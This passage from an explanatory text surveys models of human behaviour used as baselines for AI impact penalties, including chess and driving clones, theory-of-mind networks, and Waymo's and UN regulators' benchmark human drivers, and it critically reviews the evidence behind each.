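Search made next-action prediction slightly worse in Minecraft, but it can improve prediction in chess, probably because strong players search too. Jacob and colleagues tested this with Maia, a family of chess programs cloned from players at different levels on the site Lichess. Adding search raised the share of correctly predicted moves from only 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900. For the stronger group, accuracy fell to 52.4% when the search gave too little weight to the clone.

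Their paper also describes a mismatch between Maia's predictions and its playing strength. The clones of weak players seemed to play better than the people they imitated, because averaging over many players removes their individual mistakes. The clone of 1900-rated players seemed to play worse than those players in all but the fastest games. A clone's rollouts can therefore be too good or too bad, depending on whom it imitates. In Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, piKL predicted moves about as accurately as a clone but scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that clone.

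*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) studied much stronger players with a different combination. A newer Maia model proposes the 16 moves a person is most likely to play, and the chess engine Stockfish evaluates each one. A small network then learns to adjust the human model's probabilities using those evaluations. So a move that looks natural but loses a piece can become less likely, if strong players usually see the problem.

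In fast games, this lowered cross-entropy by less than half a percent for players rated 2700 to 2800, by 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 18% for those above 3000, where accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. To check that the engine was responsible, Carlson trained smaller versions on the same data, with and without its evaluations. For players above 3000, the engine's evaluations lowered cross-entropy by 9.6%, while the version without them barely improved on Maia. The same approach in Go helped predict professionals but not amateurs.

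The benefit therefore depends on whether the people being modeled calculate ahead. The data also needed cleaning. Chess programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up at least three quarters of the raw records above 3000, so a human model trained on those records would have learned to predict machines. Carlson tested only next moves, so the results don't show whether whole games played by the model would look human.

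### Drivers who hurry

Like the Minecraft models, models cloned from human drivers do better on single steps than in rollouts. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained such models on recordings of nine-second traffic scenes. The best of these, trained on 30 hours of driving, chose movements very close to the recorded ones about 95% of the time. But when it drove one car among recorded traffic, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 67% of scenes.

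Their remedy resembles piKL, except that it does the mixing during training. The simulated drivers learn by self-play to reach their destinations safely, and are penalized for departing from a clone's probabilities. Thirty minutes of recordings were enough to train a useful clone. When driving one car among recorded traffic, that clone succeeded in 37% of scenes, while the driver trained by self-play with the clone's help succeeded in 97%.

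Self-play without the clone produced drivers who rushed, much like the reward-driven builders. They finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for drivers trained with the clone. The reward favored arriving sooner, but people usually want to arrive on time without driving as fast as possible. Adding the clone reduced the average error in position along the road from 13.3 to 5.6 meters.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a similar method with a much larger imitation model. Both studies measured realism with a benchmark from the driverless-car company Waymo, which compares simulated speeds, distances and road positions with recorded ones. Higher scores are better, though differences in setup mean that the two columns aren't directly comparable:

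| Simulated drivers | Chang and colleagues | Cornelisse and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play with reward only | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| Self-play held close to a clone | 0.741 | 0.725 |
| Clone | 0.720 | – |
| Clone corrected on its own rollouts | 0.766 | 0.755 |

Mixing in a clone made self-play more realistic in both studies, but a corrected clone scored highest. *Flow-ERD* (2026) describes the correction. At each step of a rollout, the program picks whichever of the clone's most likely actions would bring the car closest to the recorded path, then trains the clone to choose that action. This teaches the clone to recover from its own small mistakes. Unlike planning, it requires no reward function.

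Cloning does require many recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their corrected clone on the full Waymo dataset, which they count as 52 days of driving. When trained on only 30 minutes, it caused a collision in 12.5% of scenes, compared with 0.7% for self-play kept close to a clone. The better method for a baseline therefore depends on whether the designer has plenty of recordings or a reliable account of what people want.

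The realism score also has a flaw that matters for baselines. A low score doesn't always mean the human model is wrong, because a recording contains only one of the things a driver might have done. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a parking lot while the simulated one continued legally down the road. The simulated driver got a low score for road position, although a real person might well have done the same.

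## Theory-of-mind networks that predict where an agent is going

The Minecraft models had the builder's blueprint, but a human model usually has to infer the goal from what the person has done so far. Theory-of-mind networks learn to do this, and some also estimate what the person believes. Beliefs matter for an impact penalty because an AI system can change what people do by telling them something. If an app wrongly tells a student that the library is closed, the student's belief changes but the library doesn't. The baseline is then what the student would have done while still believing it was open.

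### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an early network of this kind, which they called ToMnet. It has three parts. The *character net* turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The *mental state net* summarizes the current episode so far. The *prediction net* combines both summaries with the current state and returns probabilities for what the agent will do next:

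e_char = Σⱼ f(past episode j)

e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char)

P(next action) = h(current state, e_char, e_mental)

The three parts train together. In each training example, the network receives a few episodes of one unnamed agent's behavior and predicts what that agent does next. Over many agents, it learns what agents generally do and how to adjust quickly to a new one.

All the agents were programs that moved around small grids with walls and colored objects. In one experiment, some were blind, some could see only nearby squares, and some of those also had a memory. ToMnet learned to distinguish these types in agents it hadn't trained on, using only their past behavior. It also distinguished memoryless agents that followed walls on their left from those that followed walls on their right, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

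They then adapted a test that psychologists use with children. In the test, Sally puts a toy away and leaves the room, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. In the grid version, an agent sees its favorite object but has to visit another square before coming back for it. When it reaches that square, the objects sometimes swap places. If they are more than two squares away, the agent can't see the swap and starts back toward the old location.

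ToMnet received the whole grid, including the swap, and still predicted that the agent would head for the old location. It did so even when its training data contained no swaps. However, it wrongly predicted that swaps out of the agent's view would slightly affect the agent's next step.

### Why ToMnet's beliefs are hard to edit

Suppose we want to know what the agent would have done if it had known about the swap. ToMnet's summaries are lists of numbers learned in training, and no particular number represents where the agent thinks the object is. That belief may be spread over the whole list and mixed with the agent's preferences. Changing a number will usually change the prediction, but we wouldn't know which hypothetical situation the new prediction describes.

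Rabinowitz and colleagues also gave ToMnet an output for beliefs. They trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. This lets a researcher read the predicted beliefs, but changing them doesn't change the predicted action, because ToMnet computes the two outputs separately from the same hidden numbers.

One could instead change the input by editing the recording so that the agent sees the swap. But this requires inventing a history that would have produced the other belief, and the new history may change other things too.

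Naming the hidden layers after mental states doesn't solve the problem either. *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) has three layers, named for beliefs, desires and intentions, and predicted the destinations of simulated walkers far better than ToMnet did. But nothing in its training made the belief layer represent beliefs, as the paper acknowledges. Its accuracy is also puzzling, because it was almost the same after a quarter of the walk as near the end, even though the simulation drew a new destination for every walk.

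### Bayesian inverse planning

An older method has explicit beliefs and desires from the start. *Bayesian inverse planning* assumes that people choose sensible actions given what they want and believe, and then works backward from the actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used it to infer goals, and their *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011) extended it to beliefs and desires together. In its simplest form it is Bayes' rule:

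P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) · P(belief, desire)

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hungry student on a campus with food trucks. The student can see a Korean truck but walks past it and looks around the corner, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

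To see how the inference works, suppose the student's favorite is equally likely to be Korean, Lebanese or Mexican, and the student expects either a Lebanese or a Mexican truck around the corner, also with equal probability. That makes six combinations. Let the chance of walking past the Korean truck be 0.9 if the student expects their favorite around the corner and 0.1 otherwise. Let the chance of turning back be 0.1 if the favorite is Lebanese and 0.9 otherwise. Multiplying the two chances for each combination and dividing by the total gives:

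| Favorite | Expected a Lebanese truck | Expected a Mexican truck | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean | 8% | 8% | 15% |
| Lebanese | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| Mexican | 8% | 69% | 76% |

So the student probably wanted Mexican food and expected to find a Mexican truck that wasn't there. Human observers ranked the student's preferences in the same order. The full model also computes what the student can see from each spot and how that changes the student's beliefs, and it uses the Boltzmann rule to model how the student chooses actions.

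We can easily simulate a counterfactual with such a model by keeping the student's desires, changing a belief and planning again. If the student had known that the truck around the corner was Lebanese, they would most likely have gone straight to the Korean one. But somebody has to write down the possible beliefs and desires and the rules that connect them to actions. Baker and colleagues tested their model against observers' judgments of animated figures, and fitted its β to those judgments. Their results are therefore good evidence about how people interpret others, but they don't show how well the model predicts what a student does.

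### A network with separate beliefs and desires

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its network learns from recorded walks but must put its estimates of beliefs and desires into separate outputs that a user can edit.

The walkers are simulated pedestrians on a campus with 24 destinations, four for each of six kinds of errand: class, food, study, socializing, exercise and rest. Every pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of which destinations they believe are open. In reality all of them are open, so every false belief is a belief that some place is closed. For each walk, the simulator draws an errand, picks a destination for it and generates a route close to the shortest one. If w_v is the pedestrian's preference for destination v within the errand, and b_v is 1 if they believe it is open and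 0 if not, then

P(v | errand) = w_v · b_v / Σᵤ w_u · b_u

Suppose a pedestrian who wants food chooses among four places with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. If the pedestrian comes to believe that the first is closed, the probabilities of the other three rise to 50%, 30% and 20%.

The network takes in ten of the pedestrian's earlier walks, five recent ones and the current walk so far. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences over the 24 destinations and, for each destination, the probability that the pedestrian believes it is open. The goal predictor receives only these 48 numbers and a summary of the current walk, so past walks can affect the predicted destination only through the estimated preferences and beliefs.

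During training, the researchers supplied the correct preferences, beliefs and destinations, which they knew because they had set them. Afterward, the network had to infer these from the walks alone.

### How often it found the destination

These are the shares of walks by familiar pedestrians for which each model's top choice was the true destination:

| Share of walk shown | Structured network | Goal predictor with direct access to past walks | Informed Bayesian planner |
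| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 31.7% | 27.2% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 35.7% | 38.1% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 48.8% | 67.7% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 47.9% | 93.1% |

The planner is called "informed" because its assumptions about how people choose routes closely match the simulator's. Around the middle of the walk, the structured network did about as well without those assumptions. With new pedestrians, the planner was also ahead at the halfway point, 40.4% to 36.1%.

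In the last row, the network has the full path, so the pedestrian is already at the destination, yet the network still got the destination wrong 44% of the time. Doering and colleagues explain that it averages over all the steps of the walk, which reduces the weight of the final one. A forecast isn't needed at that point, but the result suggests that the network makes poor use of location.

The third column shows a network trained on the same labels, but with a goal predictor that could use the network's summaries of past walks directly. The structured network's lead over this less restricted network wasn't reliable. In a separate comparison with five training runs of each, the less restricted network was ahead, 25.3% to 19.6%.

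The belief estimates were much weaker than the destination forecasts. They were right for 76% of destinations, but pedestrians believed only 13.5% of destinations closed, so calling everything open would have been right about 86% of the time. A better measure is F1, which combines *precision* (how many of the places the network marks as believed closed really are) with *recall* (how many of the places believed closed it finds):

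F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The network's F1 on the validation walks was 33.3%. Calling everything open would score zero, and calling everything closed would score 24% (13.5% precision and 100% recall), so the network did only modestly better. With many more false beliefs in the data, its F1 rose to 52%, but calling everything closed would then have scored 46%.

Removing the belief part changed destination accuracy by less than one percentage point, but removing the desire part lowered it a lot. Pedestrians believed that at most five of the 24 places were closed, so their beliefs rarely affected where they went. A designer who chose a human model by its accuracy would therefore see no reason to keep the belief part, even though it is the only part that can be used to answer questions about beliefs.

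### Editing a belief

To ask where a pedestrian would go if they believed the café was closed, one runs the network as usual and then changes a single number:

1. Compute the 24 preferences, the 24 belief probabilities and the summary of the current walk.
2. Set the belief probability for the café to zero and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the goal predictor again on the edited numbers.
4. Compare the new destination probabilities with the old ones.

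Doering and colleagues did this halfway through each walk, for pedestrians heading to one of their favorite places. They marked the true destination as closed and the other three places for the same errand as open. The predicted probability of the true destination fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. When the researchers counted each pedestrian once instead of treating every walk as independent, the drop for new pedestrians remained significant, but the drop for familiar pedestrians became borderline significant.

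The predicted probability fell, but by far too little. A simulated pedestrian never walks to a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. The three similar places gained only about 0.6 points, even though a pedestrian on the same errand would choose among only those three.

Editing desires worked much better than editing beliefs. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with equal preferences for the four destinations of a different errand, the probability of those destinations rose by about 34 percentage points on average. The belief result matters more for the student whose app reported that the library was closed, because a penalty computed from this network would be almost zero for that false report.

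The edit also leaves the current walk unchanged, including the steps already taken toward the café. It therefore estimates what the pedestrian would do from now on with a new belief, which suits a stepwise baseline. If the baseline assumes the pedestrian held that belief from the start, the first half of the walk would have to change too.

### What the simulated pedestrians then did

In a stricter test, the researchers made the same kind of edit in both the network and the simulator. They took the network's most likely destinations after the edit, and had the simulator draw a new destination for the pedestrian with the edited belief or desire. The ranges cover familiar and new pedestrians:

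| Edit | Network's top choice matched | Simulator's choice was in network's top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief, few false beliefs in the data | 8–9% | 35–37% |
| Belief, many false beliefs | 6–8% | 35–37% |
| Desire, few false beliefs | 9–10% | 33–36% |
| Desire, many false beliefs | 18–22% | 43–47% |
| Random guess | 4% | 21% |

Even a perfect model would often predict the wrong destination, because the simulator draws destinations at random. But anyone who knew the errand could have done better by guessing among the three destinations that remain for it after a belief edit, which would be right a third of the time.

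The researchers also generated new walks from the start under the changed beliefs or desires, and gave the unedited network the first half of each. Its top choice was right in 10% to 18% of cases. This task is easier for a human model because it can observe the pedestrian's new behavior. An impact penalty can't rely on such observations, because the baseline walk never takes place.

All of this happened in a simulation whose pedestrians have exactly the kinds of mental states the network models. For instance, their preferences never change, so if one stops visiting a café, a changed belief is a good explanation, whereas a real person may just be tired of the food. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) describe a similar ambiguity in inferring how people think a machine responds to its controls, since many different beliefs can explain the same actions equally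 well. They address this by observing people on several tasks with known goals, or by assuming that people's beliefs are close to the truth. In a test with 12 players of the game Lunar Lander, the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

### Tests on real people

Two studies used recordings of people searching a damaged office building in Minecraft for injured victims. *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) had only 18 usable recordings from eight people. The researchers trained their networks on artificial rescuers with some of the habits they had noticed in people, then tested the networks on the real recordings. A network given the sequence of areas visited so far predicted the next area correctly 67.0% of the time.

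Simple hand-written rules scored 68.5%. They favored connected areas that were nearby or that the rescuer hadn't visited yet, and did not represent the rescuer's beliefs. Human observers who watched replays scored 58.2%, though they judged only a selection of the decisions. So a model can predict real people's movements fairly well without representing what they think.

In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) used 75 recordings and a model that represents the player's beliefs explicitly as a map. The map stores the probability of what is at each location. It updates when the player sees something and slowly fades as if the player were forgetting. A neural network uses the map to predict which room or victim the player will go to next, and a standard route-finding program turns that prediction into movements. Because the network predicts the goal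 from the map, one could edit the map and recompute the goal, much as in the newer network.

The basic version predicted the next room or victim correctly 73.0% of the time on held-out recordings. Accuracy rose to 84.0% when the researchers trained the network to organize its internal numbers around ten concepts, such as the time elapsed, whether a victim was in view, and what the player knew about the task. Removing the three concepts for the player's knowledge lowered accuracy to 69.2%, and also removing those for time lowered it to 41.2%. Both results are worse than the basic version's, so imposing structure on a network can reduce its accuracy if the structure leaves out something important.

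The researchers could label what each player knew because they had controlled it. For example, a beep signaled a nearby victim, but they told only some players what it meant. Oguntola and colleagues left counterfactuals to future work, but data like these would allow a real test. For players who didn't understand the beep, one could edit the model so that it treats them as understanding it, then compare its forecast with what the informed players did. As with the coin toss in the kitchen, this works best if the players who received the explanation were chosen at random. Doering and colleagues suggest a similar test outside the laboratory, using transport disruptions with known announcement times. Comparing people's routes before and after an announcement would show how a change in belief affected where they went.

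Direct labels for real people's beliefs are rarer. *BOSS* (2022) provides them for videos of people communicating without words, but these labels are far less extensive than a record of what a commuter believes about every station would be.

### When a structured model beats a black box

Black-box models such as clones need no theory of why people act, which seems safer because any such theory is partly wrong. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared models with and without such a theory in a driving simulation. A robot car had to change lanes to avoid two trucks. The best plan was to merge in front of another car, whose driver would slow down to make room.

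The structured model assumed that this driver wanted to make progress, avoid collisions, stay in lane and drive smoothly, and it learned how much each mattered to the driver. The black-box model was a neural network that predicted the driver's actions directly. Both started with recordings of the driver alone on the road.

The black-box model couldn't learn from those recordings that the driver responds to other cars, so the robot using it waited for the other car to pass. Recordings of mild interactions didn't fix this, and neither did the robot's own experience, because a robot that always waits collects no examples of merging. The black-box model matched the structured model only when the researchers added examples of the best merges, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. The structured model predicted from the start that the driver would slow down, because it assumed that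 drivers avoid collisions.

This failure would be serious for an impact penalty. A model in which the driver ignores the robot predicts the same driving whether or not the robot merges, so the robot would receive no penalty for making the driver brake.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the structured model on drivers who violated its assumptions in eight ways. Some had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive kind tried to stay in front of the robot. The structured model still usually earned the robot at least as much reward as the black box did, but this was partly luck. The model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than they did, so the robot merged boldly. This increased its reward over the whole drive because the wrong forecast made up for a planner that looked only a few steps ahead. A penalty has no such planner to correct, so it would include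 the error. The drivers in this study were all simulated too, and Swamy and colleagues expect that a black box with enough of the right data would do better than a structured model with wrong assumptions.

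## Waymo's model of an attentive human driver

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it reached her. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

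The 14 mph baseline comes from a model of a human driver. In most of the earlier cases, the model forecast how people around an AI system would behave. Here the AI system has taken over a person's job, so the model forecasts how a person would have done it. The comparison strongly favors Waymo, because a moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed and is more than five times as high at 14 mph as at 6 mph. But the result depends heavily on what "the same situation" includes.

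### What happened on 24th Street

In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead, a tall SUV. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

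The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation within a week. Its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency wants to know whether the car was cautious enough in those conditions. The answer depends largely on how the car drove before the girl appeared, whereas Waymo's comparison is about how it braked afterwards.

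### How the model driver reacts

The description in Waymo's statement fits the company's established model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), though the statement doesn't name it. A *conflict* is a situation where someone must brake or swerve at once to avoid a crash. The NIEON driver is sober, awake and looking at the road. One part of the model determines when this driver reacts, and another determines the braking or steering that follows.

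Older models often give drivers a fixed reaction time, counted from a signal such as a brake light. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that this makes simulated drivers react too slowly when a situation develops quickly and too fast when it develops slowly. It is also often unclear when the reaction time should start. If a car approaches a junction and fails to slow down, the danger doesn't appear at a single moment.

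NIEON starts the clock when something violates the driver's expectations. One way to measure this is the *surprise* of an observation:

surprise = −ln P(observation | what the driver expected)

This is the same quantity that cross-entropy averages. The driver reacts once enough surprise has built up. Suppose a driver checks the car ahead ten times a second, expects it to keep its speed, and reacts when the total reaches 9. If the car brakes so hard that each observation had a probability of only 1%, each one adds 4.6, and the driver reacts after two of them, or 0.2 seconds. If the car slows gently and each observation had a probability of 30%, each adds 1.2, and the reaction takes eight of them, or 0.8 seconds. (These numbers are only for illustration, and moving a foot to the brake takes extra time.)

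Computing surprise this way requires a second human model inside the first, to represent what drivers expect other people to do. *Measuring surprise in the wild*, by Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, used machine-learned models of road behavior for this. In a simpler version, a person watches the recording and marks where the surprise begins, which is practical but depends partly on that person's judgment.

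The general approach of modeling traffic decisions as a build-up of evidence has reasonable support. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that use it. In several comparisons, these models described the timing of people's responses better than fixed delays did, though they didn't always do better than other kinds of model. Some of them also let old evidence fade, so that small surprises in ordinary driving don't eventually add up to an emergency stop. But most of the publications didn't test their models on any data beyond what was used to fit them.

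### Sixteen fatal crashes, replayed

Waymo used *crash reconstruction* to compare its software with the NIEON driver. In this method, researchers estimate the path and speed of each vehicle in a real crash, then replay the crash in a simulator with one of the drivers replaced. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where it runs a taxi service. A first study replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) then added the NIEON driver.

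They looked at crashes in which the replaced driver has to respond to somebody else's sudden action, and left out those in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. The software got into a conflict in 16 simulations:

| | Waymo's software | NIEON driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The NIEON driver also made five of its six remaining crashes less severe. A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, but the injury figures are more informative. The software left 7% of the original injury risk, and the NIEON driver left 16%. The engineering society SAE didn't publish the paper until April 2026, but Waymo (2022) already mentions the result, so the software in the study is several years old.

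The simulations can't show whether NIEON resembles real attentive drivers, because nobody knows what such a driver would have done in those 16 conflicts, and the people who were there crashed. Waymo based the model's reaction times on recordings of everyday driving, so those times have some independent support.

Scanlon and colleagues also note that a driver who is always attentive "does not exist in the human population". This makes NIEON a demanding standard, since software that beats it should also beat people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. It is less useful for predicting what would have happened without Waymo, because some of the people driving instead would have been distracted. An impact penalty with NIEON as its baseline would penalize the car for some crashes that ordinary drivers would also have had.

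### The speed it inherits

The NIEON driver takes over only when the conflict begins, starting with the automated car's speed and position at that moment. Scanlon and colleagues chose this so they could measure how well the software gets out of a conflict separately from how well it avoids getting into one. This resembles a stepwise baseline, which also keeps everything the system did before its latest action fixed.

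In Santa Monica, then, the model driver was already doing 17 mph when the girl appeared. The resulting 14 mph can't tell us whether a person would have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time, and a small difference in speed could matter a great deal. If a driver travels at speed v, needs t seconds to start braking, brakes with deceleration b, and is a distance d away when the child appears, the impact speed is given by

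v_impact² = v² − 2b · (d − v·t)

and the car stops in time if the right-hand side is zero or less. Suppose t is 0.8 seconds and b is 8 meters per second squared. A driver who starts at 17 mph and hits the child at 14 mph must then have been 7.2 meters away when she appeared. Here is the same driver at the same distance, but at other speeds:

| Speed when the child appears | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- |
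| 20 mph | 20 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 9 mph |
| 14 mph | 4 mph |
| 12 mph | stops in time |

Waymo hasn't published its own values for this crash, so the table only shows how much the result depends on the values assumed. Under these assumptions, a person driving at 14 mph would have hit the girl at a lower speed than the Waymo did, while a person driving at 20 mph, still below the limit, would have hit her at almost 20 mph. An impact penalty based on the difference in impact speed would therefore penalize the car for causing harm in the first case and credit it for preventing harm in the second.

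The calculation also assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from a slower car. But a slower car would have been farther back when she ran out, and she might have crossed ahead of it, or noticed it and waited. A full baseline would therefore need to model the child as well as the driver.

In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a careful driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking a different route. One could also go further back and ask what would have happened without Waymo. The passenger would have reached the school some other way, and there might have been no car on that stretch of 24th Street at that moment.

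Having NIEON inherit the car's speed doesn't always favor Waymo. Waymo reports that in the first Chandler study, its software prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal crashes without any urgent maneuver, for example by slowing down early to let another vehicle turn. Those cases never became conflicts, so the comparison with NIEON leaves out the crashes that the software prevented this way.

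### A driver who keeps revising the plan

In June 2026, Waymo introduced a more complete human model than NIEON, called the "Reference Driver", or ReD (Waymo, 2026). Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo had developed it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Communications* published in 2026. While NIEON deals mainly with when a person reacts, ReD covers the whole response, including whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both, and any later change of mind.

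*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. "Surprise" here covers unwelcome events as well as unlikely ones, so a driver who wants to avoid a crash counts a crash as very surprising. At each moment, the simulated driver goes through four steps:

1. Observe how large the other car looks and how fast it is growing in the field of view. If the car has width w and distance d, and the gap is closing at speed v, its visual angle is about w/d and grows at about w·v/d². At twice the distance, the growth is only a quarter as fast, and below a certain threshold the driver doesn't notice it.
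2. Imagine many paths the other car might take, with a preference for those that follow the rules of the road. Once the other car starts breaking a rule, this preference weakens.
3. Add up how badly the current plan seems to be going. As long as the total stays below a threshold, keep the plan and extend it by one step.
4. If the total reaches the threshold, compare a limited number of new plans and choose the one with the lowest *expected free energy*.

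The last quantity is

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value is high if the driver can expect to keep up speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh maneuvers, keep a safe distance and avoid a collision or at least soften it. Epistemic value is high if the plan will produce useful information, such as a better view. Removing epistemic value made little difference in the main tests, where the model therefore worked much like an ordinary planner with a list of goals.

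The simulated driver in Waymo's model makes mistakes because of limited eyesight, trust in other drivers and too little time to compare plans, whereas a Boltzmann-rational model makes them at random. In one simulation, the driver is following another car at 15 meters per second, with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the car ahead brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to accumulate enough evidence for a new plan and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

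### Two scenarios for fitting, one for testing

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behavior in two scenarios. In one, the car ahead suddenly brakes. The model reproduced the main finding of earlier research, that people react faster and brake harder in more urgent situations.

In the other, an oncoming car veers into the driver's lane. The human data came from *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), which studied how people choose an evasive maneuver in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. When the other car cut across steeply, most participants escaped toward the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, they typically steered toward the shoulder. At an angle in between, there was no clear way out and most participants crashed.

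The model also crashed in 82% of its runs at the middle angle. When the researchers let it compare ten times as many plans, the crash rate fell to 52%, which suggests that limited planning explains some of the crashes. Uncertainty about where the other car would go also contributed. At the shallow angle, however, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

For the third scenario, the researchers kept the same settings and used data from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, that they had not used to fit the model. A car turns right at a red light into the lane of a driver who has a green light. Each of the two variants had first responses from 26 people, and the researchers ran the model 96 times per variant. Both people and the model avoided most crashes when the turning car first stopped at the line, but often crashed when it came through without stopping.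 The model's median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of people's.

This is a good result for a new scenario, and a harder test than most models in the review by Bontje and colleagues have faced. The researchers did tailor the model somewhat, by writing the relevant traffic rule into it separately for each scenario. The model's reaction times also varied less than people's, just as the simulated cooks and office days in earlier sections varied too little, probably because every run used the same settings, as if one person had driven them all. In the variant without a stop, about one participant in ten crashed without reacting at all, perhaps because they were distracted, which the model doesn't simulate.

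The researchers also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the simulated driver reacted too quickly and avoided every crash in the variant without a stop. It also avoided every crash there when it had no uncertainty about the other car's path. Both versions drove better in that scenario than the full model, but represented human drivers less accurately.

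Waymo describes the Reference Driver as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver", but the published model imitates what ordinary participants did in a simulator, including their crashes. One group of settings can't represent both the ordinary drivers needed for an impact baseline and the good drivers needed for a safety standard.

Waymo also says that ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of a conflict, which NIEON leaves out. The three main scenarios provide little evidence for this, because the experimenters staged the conflict in each one. In the braking scenario, the simulated driver's target speed is just its starting speed. The scenarios also involve only one other vehicle and no pedestrians. To recompute the Santa Monica baseline with ReD, somebody would still have to decide how fast a person wants to drive past a school. Recordings of human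 drivers on 24th Street at 8:30 on school mornings would help.

### Benchmark drivers in a UN regulation

Regulators also use models of human drivers. United Nations Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driver. Such a system must not cause a crash that a person could have prevented. To identify those crashes, the regulation provides models of a "competent and careful" driver to run in simulations of the same traffic situation. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) addresses the separate problem of how the simulated situation should describe real traffic.

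*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested two of these models on cut-ins, where a slower car suddenly moves into the lane ahead.

The driver in the first model waits until the other car has moved more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. NIEON's designers wanted to avoid this fixed reaction time. During those 1.15 seconds, a car drifting sideways at half a meter per second moves another 0.6 meters, and one drifting at 1.5 meters per second moves 1.7 meters, about the width of a small car.

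The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger.

The researchers took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They removed the driver's braking from each recording, kept the car at constant speed from that point, and let a model decide when to brake. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

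| Compared with the real driver | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Didn't brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |

The first model's median delay was half a second, while the Fuzzy Safety Model typically braked 0.7 seconds before the real driver. The first model's three crashes all happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The Fuzzy Safety Model once braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful and that the second may be too careful.

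The three crashes are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose only events in which the real driver had avoided a crash, and another attentive person might have crashed in a few of them. The first model's late braking is better evidence against it, since it braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. Olleja and colleagues recommend also testing benchmark drivers on actual crashes, and suggest considering NIEON's approach in future models.

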